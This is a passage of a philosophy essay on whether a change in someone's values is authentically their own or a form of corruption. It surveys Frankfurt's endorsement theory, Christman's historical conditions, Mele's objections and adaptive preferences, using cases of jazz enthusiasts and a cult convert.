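# When a change in someone's values is their own: criteria for telling authentic value change from corruption

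## What separates a change of values that is one's own from one that is not?

People's values change over a lifetime through influences such as argument, friendship, parenthood, illness, schooling and propaganda. Philosophers who write about personal autonomy, or self-government, have long tried to say which of a person's motives are really that person's own. The same question arises when someone starts or stops caring about something. Is the change their own, or did it merely happen to them? Philosophers mostly agree about extreme cases such as brainwashing, but they agree much less about what makes those changes not the person's own.

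Three cases from the researcher Nora Ammann illustrate the difficulty. Daniel goes to a concert with a friend who adores jazz, and dozes through parts of it. He suspects he is missing something in the music, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. His attention wanders at first, but he eventually loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa also starts out indifferent to jazz and comes to love it, but she does so after joining a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs on its members. Finley has no view of jazz until a video platform's recommender system starts showing Finley clips about the joys of jazz. Within a few weeks, Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books on the subject.

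Most people will accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's. Finley's is harder to judge. Finley never went looking for jazz, the platform picks its videos largely for commercial reasons, and such platforms can feed compulsive habits, but nobody drugged Finley or held Finley captive. All three people end up with the same harmless value, so the value itself cannot be what separates the cases. Outside influence alone cannot separate them either, since Daniel would probably never have started without his friend. Ammann suggests that the difference lies in how far the person steers the process and can halt or redirect it, which is one candidate among several.

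### Terms

In *Moral Responsibility*, Alfred Mele (2025) restates a definition of valuing that he has used since 1995. A person at least "thinly" values something at a given time if and only if they then have a positive motivational attitude towards it and believe it to be good. A smoker who craves cigarettes but thinks them worthless does not value them, and someone who thinks opera is good but has no inclination to hear any does not value opera. Mele offers the definition only to make his meaning clear, but its thinness is useful here. David Lewis, for instance, held that to value something is to desire to desire it. That definition builds a kind of approval into every value, so adopting it would partly settle, without argument, whether approval makes a value one's own.

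Someone's values change when they replace one value with another, add a new one, or come to hold an old one in a more exact form, as when someone who took honesty to mean not telling lies starts to object to misleading silences too. If Elsa claps along only because she fears punishment, her behaviour has changed but her values have not. Someone who wanted a box for the chocolates in it, and loses interest on finding it empty, has learned a fact about the box without changing their values. We can redescribe any change of values as learning a fact if we suppose a deep enough value that stayed constant. For example, we could say that Daniel valued pleasure all along and discovered that jazz supplies it. Because such a redescription is always available, it explains very little.

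Autonomy is self-government, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual conditions for it into two families. Competency conditions include rational thought, self-control and freedom from things like debilitating illness and systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense the person's own. An authentic value change is therefore a change in what a person values that counts as the person's own. This does not imply a true self that was hidden all along, and nothing in Daniel's story requires him to have had a hidden love of jazz. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* reports that philosophers disagree about whether a true self exists and whether autonomy needs one. "Value corruption" can mean either a change that is not the person's own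 or a change that damages the person's values by some standard. This section concerns only the first.

One can also ask whether a whole person is autonomous (global autonomy) or whether a single motive or act is (local autonomy). *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy* (2002) argues that philosophers often conflate the two. Whether a changed value is someone's own is a local question, because Elsa may run her finances and friendships well and still have a love of jazz that is not hers.

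### Four questions that come apart

Whether a new value is the person's own is a separate question from whether the value is good, whether whoever influenced the person acted wrongly, and whether the person is morally responsible for acting on it. These questions are easy to confuse, and an answer to one is often poor evidence about the others.

Whether a person's values are their own is a separate question from whether those values are good. O'Shea's *Autonomy and Orthonomy* observes that contemporary theories typically deny that an autonomous act has to be good or rational. Lucas Swaine thinks this is a defect. He argues that on most accounts a person can be autonomous while doing morally heinous things, and he proposes replacing the notion with an "ethical autonomy" tied to moral character. His complaint only makes sense if the usual notion does separate the two questions. Values can also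 improve without being the person's own. Mele imagines Mike, a nasty little boy whose values manipulators replace with kind ones while he sleeps. The next day Mike is kind to a playmate. His values are better, but other people plainly put them there.

Whether the influencer acted wrongly is also separate from whether the change is the person's own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. It would plausibly have been better for Irving to find another way, but his tactic supports a decision that is Tonya's own. The philosopher Sophie Gibert goes further and holds that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. If so, studying the target's deliberation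 would not be the way to find the wrong. Values can also change without any wrongdoer, as when a brain disease turns a gentle person callous. Philosophers also dispute whether an algorithm, which has no intentions, can manipulate people in the full sense, but Finley would not learn from the answer whether the love of jazz is Finley's own.

Responsibility for a change is easily confused with ownership of it. On one standard view, being morally responsible for something means being a sensible target of attitudes such as gratitude and resentment because of it. Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, discusses David Velleman's case of a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor difference, hears his own replies getting sharper, and parts from the friend in anger. He later realises that old grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship,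 and he feels that his resentment was speaking, not he. Velleman does not count the outburst as fully autonomous, but most people would still blame the man for it. Velleman replies that the man is to blame for failing to keep watch on his resentment. Arpaly points out that people still blame someone who had no such precaution available, or who tried it and failed. She draws the modest conclusion, which seems right, that nobody may simply assume that a theory of autonomy settles who is responsible for what.

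Philosophers wrote much of the best work on altered values with moral responsibility in mind. Mele's argument about manipulated agents concerns their responsibility for what they do, and Harry Frankfurt, whose theory of endorsement is the best known, also began with responsibility. In a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), John Martin Fischer describes two "parallel literatures", on responsibility and on autonomy, with similar analyses, similar objections and surprisingly little contact. He thinks Frankfurt and others gradually moved from responsibility to autonomy and mixed up considerations relevant to each.

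Fischer holds that responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for autonomy. If he is right, someone whom manipulation leaves not responsible for acting on a value is also not acting autonomously, but if they remain responsible, it is still open whether the value is their own. Even the first inference concerns only the autonomy of the act, and an act can fail to be autonomous for reasons unrelated to where the person's values came from. The reasons for each verdict about responsibility therefore matter. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike responsible for his kindness because manipulators implanted the kind values without Mike's consent and Mike had no chance of acting kindly otherwise. These reasons bear on whether the values are Mike's at least as directly as on whether he deserves credit.

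Someone who thinks she ought to prepare her class but reads a novel instead is responsible for the lapse. This is an objection to any theory that holds people responsible only for actions that accord with what they think is defensible. Fischer notes that the same requirement may still be a sound part of a theory of autonomy. The objection loses most of its force when applied to value change, which concerns a person's standing values rather than her failures to live up to them.

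### Where philosophers have looked, and what would count as success

The main proposals offer five criteria for whether a value is a person's own. The first is present attitude, meaning whether the person approves of the value when they think about it. The second is history, meaning how the value came about and whether the process bypassed the person's ability to assess it. The third is responsiveness to reasons, meaning whether the person would revise the value on meeting good reasons against it. The other two are whether the person approved of the change beforehand and what an idealised self, better informed or with longer to reflect, would say about it. Elsa quite possibly passes on present attitude, since the cult is unlikely to have left her regretting her love of jazz, but she does badly on history. Daniel does well on history and, more tentatively, on prior approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia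 of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), which divides the field a little differently, notes that philosophers often combine several conditions in one account. It also lists incompatibilists, who hold that no one governs themselves if events beyond their control determine their motives. They may be right, but if determinism is also true, neither Daniel nor Elsa governs themselves, so this condition can't distinguish their cases.

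A criterion should at least get the clear cases right. Brainwashing and addiction are the standard examples of threats to autonomy, so the criterion should imply that Elsa's change of values is not her own and, presumably, that Daniel's is his own.

A criterion for authentic value change should also leave room for ordinary upbringing and education. Nobody chooses their first values. Arpaly argues that a largely self-made character is the exception, and that much of what people are like comes from early upbringing and from reinforcement that no one intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy in moral philosophy distinguishes autonomy as an ideal, which perhaps no one attains, from basic autonomy, which any plausible account must grant to most adults who are free of debilitating illness and oppressive conditions. A criterion that demands consent to whatever formed one's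 values is therefore too strict, because it will disqualify nearly everybody.

Michael McKenna says that which values children start with is a matter of luck, so how they acquired them has no bearing on whether they are slightly responsible when they first act on them. Mele replies with the reverse of Mike's case. Mickey is a kind boy who has only just reached the age of responsibility, and manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight. Blaming him for his cruelty the next morning seems unfair, although he was not responsible for his original kindness either. Mele suggests that this is partly because Mickey had some modest control over his old values, having learned from the consequences of his actions and adjusted some of his behaviour. The implanted values are also very different from his old ones, and he would have been very unlikely to be cruel without the manipulators. If Mele is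 right, an upbringing and an overnight implant can differ even though the child chose neither, but these reasons do not yet give a general account of the difference.

Finally, someone who does not already know whether a change is the person's own should be able to use the criterion to find out. A circular criterion fails this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy, it is very difficult to separate reasoning that confers autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without implicitly appealing to autonomy itself. Calling Elsa's reflection "distorted" does not explain why it doesn't count, unless one can say what distortion is.

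A definition can also fail because nobody can apply it. Ahlin (2017), in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires*, surveys theories of authenticity by type and concludes that no one can develop a reliable method for telling whether a desire is authentic, so authenticity should have no place in the practice of informed consent. This is a serious worry for a doctor who would have to judge a patient's desires. But Daniel and Elsa could still differ in whether their changes of values are their own, even if nobody can reliably tell.

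### Procedure and substance

Most accounts of personal autonomy are procedural. They judge a value by the process behind it, typically some form of critical reflection, and place no restriction on its content. Their appeal is that they are neutral about how to live well, so a monk, a stockbroker and a jazz fan can all be autonomous. Substantive accounts add that the content of the value matters, or that the person must be in touch with genuine reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the stronger and weaker versions with Susan Wolf and Paul Benson. Wolf requires "normative competency", the capacity to tell right from wrong. Benson at first also held a strong view, but later proposed the weaker condition that a person regard themselves as worthy to act, which requires self-trust and self-respect but no particular values.

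The case for adding substantive conditions to an account of autonomy rests on people who adopt oppressive ways of life by an apparently faultless procedure. Fischer considers a wife who sincerely thinks it right to defer to her husband. He leaves open whether she is autonomous when she defers, but he gives a reason not to deny it too quickly. If she stood up for her own interests while believing that she ought not to, it would be odd to be confident that she was then acting autonomously. Critics also object that substantive accounts confuse personal autonomy with moral autonomy and set a standard that few people meet.

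Procedural accounts also rely on standards, because reflection and reasoning have norms that a person can misapply or reject. Still, a standard for reasoning well assumes much less than a list of correct values. The jazz example makes it easy to overlook why this difference matters, since hardly anyone thinks worse of a person for liking jazz. Suppose that Daniel had instead spent those weeks listening to a preacher of contempt for foreigners, free to leave whenever he liked and weighing objections as they occurred to him, and had come away contemptuous. If a procedural account implies that his liking for jazz is his own because of how he came to it, it probably implies the same about his contempt. A strong substantive account can avoid that conclusion, but only by including a view about which values are correct, and then whether a value is his depends at least partly on whether it is good.

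## Is a value yours if you endorse it on reflection?

On the simplest procedural accounts of autonomy, whether a value is yours depends only on how your attitudes fit together now. It doesn't matter where the value came from, so long as you endorse it on reflection. This view is appealing because if Daniel thinks about his love of jazz and is glad to have it, it is hard to see how anyone else could tell him that it isn't his.

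Most of this literature concerns desires rather than values. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014) observe that some philosophers ask which desires are a person's own to explain freedom or autonomy, while others want to explain what it is to value something. The difference between a desire and a value matters when a person's whole outlook changes at once.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

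Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or get on with some work. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and may even arrange things so that he can't.

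Most people who want to have a desire also want it to move them to act. Someone who wants to want to concentrate on his work, for example, usually hopes that this desire will get him working. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves, or would move, a person to act their will. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He calls a creature without them a "wanton". A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it.

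Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. By forming this volition, he identifies with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the craving. He can therefore sensibly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving occurs in him. The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he does not care which one moves him to act. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt denies that this man's will is free, since the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because his wanting the craving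 to move him is part of why it does.

Applied to changes of value, this gives a test that is fairly easy to pass. Finley's new passion for jazz is Finley's own if Finley wants to act on it, but not if Finley keeps opening the video platform while wishing to be rid of the obsession. Even the willing addict's craving counts as his own, despite its chemical origin and its grip on him.

### What counts as the person's standpoint

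Frankfurt revised the account several times. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), he describes identification as willing acceptance of one's own attitudes. This acceptance can be weary as well as approving, so a man may accept his timidity without admiring it. Frankfurt thinks people accept their attitudes by default and rarely notice doing so. They notice when they refuse, as when a father finds in himself a sudden wish to kill the son he loves. On Frankfurt's view, the father does not have even a weak reason to act on this wish, because he gives it no place among his goals. Frankfurt calls a person wholehearted when no higher-order desire conflicts with the desire that moves them.

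Frankfurt later also explained identification through satisfaction. His 1992 paper *The Faintest Passion*, quoted by Peeters (2016) in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, defines satisfaction as a state of the whole psychic system that consists in the absence of any tendency to alter its condition. On this view, a person's standpoint lies in whatever they accept without reservation or restlessness. Frankfurt adds that caring about something takes more than accepting a desire for it. Someone may be willing to flick a crumb off the table but not mind if the urge vanished. People who care about something want to go on wanting it, and feel it as a lapse if they neglect it.

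Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) replaces higher-order desires with evaluative judgments. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees nothing at all in its favour. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that they would put forward, in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment, as defining a good and defensible life, and they make up the standpoint from which the person judges the world. Watson also thinks that Frankfurt misdescribes how people deliberate, because they usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires they want to act on.

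Michael Bratman gives the central role to plans and policies. Suppose a woman thinks careers in medicine and music would be equally worthwhile, and settles on medicine. Her judgment about what is good did not decide between them, but her commitment now shapes what she studies, where she lives and what she takes seriously. Bratman holds that policies about which desires to treat as reasons, such as giving no weight to one's wish for revenge, belong to a person's standpoint because they connect the person's thought and action over time. According to Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman's later work also requires this standpoint to be suitably coherent before any part of it can represent where the person stands.

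Bratman's account fits people who stay the same better than people who change, because people often begin to adopt a new value by breaking an old policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy notes that people can govern themselves while abandoning their plans, and even while rejecting the long-term values behind them. For example, a medical student who leaves school to play the cello has not necessarily lost control of her life.

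### The regress

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that second-order desires are just more desires. The unwilling addict has a craving, a desire to refrain, and a desire that the desire to refrain should win. The last of these adds another competing desire, and it is unclear why it should count as his own more than the others do. He might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, just as Frankfurt's wanton does not care which of his first-order desires does. If a third-order desire has to settle that, the same question arises about it, and so on without end. Peeters notes that this raises two problems, namely where the series stops and why a desire should have authority over another just because it is about it.

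Frankfurt anticipated the regress of higher-order desires in 1971. He wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work, he can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise. Watson replied that this looks like an arbitrary refusal to continue the regress, and that if decisive commitment makes a desire one's own, the orders of desire don't explain ownership, since people can commit themselves directly to courses of action.

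In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt answered with an analogy to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could always check the total again, but if they have no doubts and expect no conflicting result, stopping isn't arbitrary. The same goes for someone who has thought about a desire, found no conflict and decided in its favour.

The analogy shows that stopping can be reasonable, but it is less helpful on authority. Checking a sum is worthwhile because there is a correct total that competent adders tend to reach. If someone tampered with a man's mind so that he always took seven and five to make thirteen, he would get the same total every time and feel no doubt, but his lack of doubt would be evidence only that he was consistent.

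Satisfaction stops the regress more cleanly because it is the absence of an inclination to change, and an absence needs no endorsement. Peeters objects that this makes satisfaction too weak and that it clashes with Frankfurt's picture of persons as active. Someone might have no inclination to change because they are exhausted or sedated. Frankfurt does require the absence of restlessness to come from the person's appreciation of their own condition, which would presumably rule out sedation. But then the quality of that appreciation also matters, and the definition of satisfaction includes no standard for judging it.

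Watson himself avoids the regress by arguing that nobody can coherently step back from all of their ends and principles at once, because they can reject some only on the basis of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that people can be alienated from their evaluative judgments and plans as well as from their desires. The only attitude that seems exempt is the desire to govern oneself, and if that desire lies behind everything a person does, it can't be used to tell the person's own motives from the rest. Both may be right, because Watson's claim concerns the whole set of values and the reply works best against single judgments. A person can still question any one value by asking whether it fits with the others.

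### Should reflection always win?

Frankfurt in 1971 and Watson both side with a person's reflective attitudes when these clash with more immediate ones. In 1986 Marilyn Friedman asked why reflective attitudes should correct immediate ones but never the reverse. She was thinking of people whose considered principles come from an oppressive upbringing. A woman might sincerely believe that a wife belongs at home and want to be content there, yet be restless and miserable and long for a job. On Frankfurt's early account, her longing is the attitude that isn't truly her own. Friedman suggested that it might be a better guide to what she cares about than her principles are, and that she could reasonably revise the principles in light of it.

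In one of Watson's own examples, a man thinks that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. On Watson's account, these inclinations lie entirely outside the man's standpoint, but many readers will suspect that he would be better off without his belief about the devil.

Watson has a partial answer, because he does not count every apparent moral judgment as one of a person's values. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying in their marriage. Watson treats the recoil as mere acculturation and sides with the person's current judgment. This helps only when that judgment already conflicts with the person's upbringing, whereas in Friedman's kind of case the upbringing has shaped the judgment too.

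David Velleman worries that siding with one part of oneself can be psychologically harmful. His example, as Peeters recounts it, is Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father, acknowledged only the love, and became ill. Velleman suggests that the illness came from something like the cure Frankfurt prescribes for ambivalence. Frankfurt replies that repression pushes a desire out of consciousness, whereas identifying with an opposing desire does not. That seems right, since a man can refuse to act on his hatred while admitting that he feels it. But it doesn't explain why the hatred should not be part of what he really feels about his father.

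Frankfurt's later work concedes much to Friedman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* reports his example of a mother who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but finds that she can't. Frankfurt says she may be glad to have put her need for the relationship above what she had judged best. He also says that if he concluded that his children's well-being was not worth seeking, he would probably go on loving them and would not be alienated from that love. Watson too came to separate what people care about from what they value, according to Metapsychology's review of *Agency and Answerability*, though Frankfurt complained that Watson's picture of agency was still too evaluative.

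If the mother's love shows where she stands better than her considered judgment does, then a higher place in the hierarchy can't be what makes an attitude hers. Frankfurt's best reply to Friedman is probably that the restless wife is not wholehearted about staying at home, so her endorsement of that life does not count. But this shows only that the wife is divided, and she would be equally divided whether it was her endorsement or her restlessness that was not her own.

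This kind of division is also normal while values are changing. Daniel, a few weeks into his listening, is bored by some of what he hears and wants not to be. Wholeheartedness gives a clear answer about him before he starts and after he finishes, but not much of one in between. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that wholeheartedness is not even an ideal, because ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being. The restless wife may be an example, if her discontent eventually leads her to a life that suits her.

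### The convert who approves

A thorough conversion causes the opposite difficulty, because it can leave a person with no inner conflict. Suppose that along with a love of jazz, Elsa's cult gave her the wish to act on that love, the belief that jazz is the highest human achievement, and a lifelong policy of putting concerts before everything else. She feels no restlessness about this. On Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's accounts, her love of jazz now seems to be her own. She also approves of the conversion, but her approval is based on attitudes the cult gave her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents brainwashed endorsement as a general worry for accounts that rely on present coherence, and Joe Carlsmith has a related worry about procedures of reflection that merely ratify themselves.

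The difficulty is sharper for values than for cravings. A value in the thin sense includes the belief that its object is good, so anyone who acquires a new value also acquires a new evaluative judgment. On Watson's account, such judgments make up the person's standpoint, so a new value comes with some of its own endorsement. Watson discusses a mild form of this problem, in which a strong desire leads someone to think its object worthwhile, but only while the desire lasts. Afterwards, they regret having been influenced in this way. That regret depends on the old judgment returning once the desire passes, and in Elsa's case it never returns.

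Frankfurt accepts this result. In a footnote to his 1971 paper, he supposes that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He says that both men may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, although neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, either of which would have turned on the same light. Mele quotes two later statements of the view. In 1988 Frankfurt wrote that the causes of a person's identifications are irrelevant to whether the person acts freely or is morally responsible. In 2002 he wrote that if someone acts on a desire without reservation and is wholeheartedly behind it, then for the purposes of responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way." He added one requirement, that the person's desires and attitudes be relatively well integrated into their general psychic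 condition, because otherwise they are not genuinely the person's.

These statements are mainly about responsibility rather than ownership. But the integration requirement concerns whether a desire is a person's own, and in the 2005 lectures Frankfurt applies the same view directly to character. Aristotle held that people are responsible for their characters because they partly caused them. Frankfurt thinks this is a mistake, because people make attitudes their own by identifying with them, whether or not they caused them. Someone who did cause a trait in themselves can stop being responsible for its continuing if they renounce it and struggle conscientiously against it. Nobody designs their own life from scratch, and Frankfurt sees no reason why causes outside a person's control, even blind chance, could not produce a harmonious will.

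A strength of this position is that it can count values as a person's own even when they come from an ordinary upbringing or change when the person has a child. But these examples show only that some unchosen causes are harmless, not that all of them are, and Mele offers his cases of overnight value reversal as exceptions.

Anyone who accepts Frankfurt's reply also has to accept that Elsa's love of jazz is as much her own as Daniel's is his, and that a manipulator can make the result more authentic by being more thorough. Elsa's new value would not be hers until the cult had removed her doubts about it. The integration requirement doesn't prevent this. A single implanted value may fit badly with the rest, but a cult that can change one value can perhaps change the neighbouring ones to match. If a rival cult then captured Elsa and made her despise jazz wholeheartedly, her contempt would be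 her own as well. She would disapprove of each conversion beforehand and approve of it afterwards, and Frankfurt's account gives no reason to prefer either opinion.

Frankfurt can still say that the cult wronged Elsa, and even that it forced the conversion on her and she later made the result her own. But his criterion would then determine only whether Elsa's value is hers now, not whether the change was hers. In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm makes a related complaint, that philosophical accounts of freedom typically leave out the freedom to change what one cares about.

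### What endorsement can still show

Successful indoctrination and weeks of careful listening both tend to leave people glad of the result, so their gladness is weak evidence of which one took place. Disapproval is stronger evidence. Suppose Finley thinks it over calmly and still finds jazz good and feels drawn to it, but wishes to care about it much less because it has crowded out friends and work that matter more to Finley. Then the value took hold, or has persisted, without the support of most of what Finley cares about. That is a sign of corruption, meaning that the change is not Finley's own, and Finley can notice it without knowing anything about recommender systems.

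This test is least useful for the most thorough changes, which are also the ones people have most reason to worry about. If people can reject some of their values only on the basis of others, they need unchanged values to judge the changed ones by. Someone whose taste in music has changed, but little else, has plenty of these, whereas Elsa after the full conversion has almost none.

Disowning a value isn't proof of corruption either. The restless wife disowns her longing for a job, and a convert may disown her affection for the family she left behind. In both cases reflection reveals a conflict, and the person still has to decide which side to trust. She would naturally want to know how each side of the conflict arose, but on Frankfurt's view their origins alone cannot make either side more or less her own.

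## Must you be able to accept how you came to hold the value?

Frankfurt holds that the origin of a value doesn't affect whether it is a person's own. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, disagrees. He grants that nobody is self-made, but he thinks even lifelong harmony among a person's desires can't rule out manipulation. He therefore considers a desire's history, but lets the person who has the desire judge that history. Roughly, a desire is your own if you went along with the way it developed, or would have if you had been paying attention.

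### Christman's conditions

Christman's 1991 account has three conditions, which Mele quotes and then criticises in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Second, this lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection. Third, the reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception. Christman uses "desire" broadly, and in his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he says he hopes the account will also cover values and character traits.

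People rarely watch their own values forming, so the non-resistance condition is mostly about whether they would have resisted if they had. The condition about inhibiting factors is meant to stop a regress like the one Watson found in Frankfurt's account. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, lists some of Christman's examples of these factors, including uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and the lack of a minimal education. The standard of rationality is low. It excludes glaring inconsistencies among the person's beliefs, and it requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Christman refuses to require objectively good reasons for the desire, because a person's autonomy would then no longer depend on their own judgments.

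Suppose an army officer spends a year arguing with a pacifist friend and reading about bombing campaigns. He dreads becoming a pacifist, since he would lose his career and most of his friends, but the arguments convince him and he resigns. He was sober, consistent and honest with himself throughout. He fought the conclusion but never objected to the reading or the arguing. If "resisting the development" of a value includes reluctance about the outcome, Christman's account disqualifies some of the most carefully considered conversions. It is better to read the phrase as opposition to the process, in which case the officer meets Christman's condition.

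*Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, a later chapter by Christman, describes a case of indoctrination in which a woman remains devoted to revolutionary activities only because people once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she fought her captors' efforts to convert her, her devotion fails the non-resistance condition. If they wore her down until she stopped fighting, it fails because torture inhibits reflection. Elsa, who joined her jazz cult and may never have resisted anything, fails only because of the drugs and the coercion.

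The conditions get these cases right, but in Elsa's case the verdict comes from a list of inhibiting factors, and Elsa has no say in what goes on it. That fits awkwardly with another claim Christman made in 1991, that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who would autonomously want their choices formed that way. Killmister also finds the two ideas hard to reconcile.

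### Mele's objection

Mele objects that these conditions concern only how a desire began. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) recounts Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful reflection, makes herself a heroin addict so that she can experience addiction directly. She doesn't resist the development of her craving, because she arranged it. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that it would be best to shed the craving, but she can't. On Christman's original account the craving is still her own, but Mele thinks she plainly isn't autonomous in continuing to have it. He proposes that a person autonomously possesses a desire only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to do so.

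Alice's craving is not a value in the thin sense if she doesn't believe that heroin is good, but a similar case can arise with a value. Suppose a young lawyer deliberately trains herself to care about winning. Years later she still thinks winning is good, but judges that it would be best to care about it much less, and finds that she can't. Mele's objection seems right about the ambition she is now stuck with. But the original change may still have been her own, because she chose it with a clear head, even though she can't undo it now.

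Christman responded by adding a requirement about the present. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) restates it as requiring that the person also be minimally rational about the desire at the time in question, with no obvious conflicts of desire that significantly affect their behaviour. Alice presumably fails this requirement, but a sprinter in another of Mele's examples meets it. She hears a shout on the starting line and feels a slight desire to stay put, which conflicts with her desire to run, but she runs anyway because pranksters have shouted at her before.

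In the same reply, Christman admits two further problems. First, irrelevant accidents could affect how someone would have reacted to the development of a desire. Second, he might love being able to play the piano but hate his teacher's methods. If he had resisted those lessons as a boy, it would be strange to conclude that his love of the piano is not his own.

### From resistance to alienation

By the time of *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman had replaced non-resistance with non-alienation. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes the new conditions, which apply to a person's basic values and commitments. The person must be competent to act on the value and generally able to reflect on it critically. It must also be true that if they reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of how it arose, they would not be alienated from it. Being alienated here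 means feeling and judging that the value can't be part of an acceptable story of one's life. Finally, this imagined reflection must be free of distortion. Christman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient for autonomy.

Alienation is stronger than a lack of enthusiasm. In the chapter with the revolutionary, Christman describes it as feeling constricted by a trait, as though by an external force, and wanting to reject it and resist its effects. People can have mixed feelings about a value without being alienated from it, so this account is more lenient than Frankfurt's toward someone like Daniel halfway through his weeks of listening. It also covers the piano lessons, because someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out. So you don't have to accept how you came to hold a value, as long as you can accept the value itself once you know its history.

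Asking how the person would respond in a variety of conditions presumably makes the test depend less on chance. But the result may still depend on how someone describes the history. A man may be comfortable hearing that his parents taught him to be thrifty but object to hearing that they conditioned him to be thrifty by withholding affection when he overspent, although both descriptions could be true. Christman asks for an adequate description, but it is not obvious how much detail or what tone that requires.

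Quante thinks "alienation" is ambiguous. If any degree of it disqualifies a value, the test is about as demanding as Frankfurt's wholeheartedness, which Christman rejected as unrealistic. If only deep alienation does, the test rules out little more than cases in which a person cannot present a minimally settled sense of herself to others. Quante prefers to treat people as autonomous until there is reason to challenge this. A review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also finds hypothetical reflection too weak a requirement. Suppose Finley learns how the recommender system works and is embarrassed for an afternoon. If only deep alienation disqualifies a value, Finley's love of jazz passes easily, and I think most people would agree with that result.

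The revision has a drawback that matters more for sudden changes of value than for settled traits. If the revolutionary fought her captors, that counts against the change under the 1991 conditions. The later account depends instead on how she would respond now, after her captors have changed her. If she would disavow her cause on recovering the memory, it is not her own. But if she would thank her captors for opening her eyes, only the condition about distorted reflection can stop the cause from counting as hers. Weimer raises the related doubt that a person's response to such a thought experiment depends on her current mental structure, which may itself be the product of mind control.

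Killmister defends Christman against a version of this worry. In the example, Meredith's much older partner tells her he would find her more attractive with larger breasts, and after reflecting, she decides to have surgery. Critics say that if she has fully absorbed patriarchal norms, she will endorse the upbringing that gave them to her, so Christman's test can't detect the problem. Killmister replies that if only some of Meredith's attitudes are indoctrinated, she can weigh those against the rest, and any that survive have plausibly become hers. If all of her attitudes are indoctrinated, anyone who overrules her must be appealing to a true self that existed before any socialisation.

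This is a good reply about upbringing. It works less well for the revolutionary, because she already had an ordinary adult's values before the kidnapping, so one can side with the woman who fought back without believing in a self that existed before any social influence.

### The fox and the grapes

Values can also change without a person noticing, even when no captor or cult is involved. Jon Elster's best-known example is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) defines adaptive preference formation as the unconscious altering of preferences in light of the options available. Elster thinks it undermines autonomy. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people knowingly adjust what they want to what they can get. For example, a student might accept that she will never be a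 concert violinist and set about learning to love teaching. She and the fox both give up something out of reach, so what makes his change worse?

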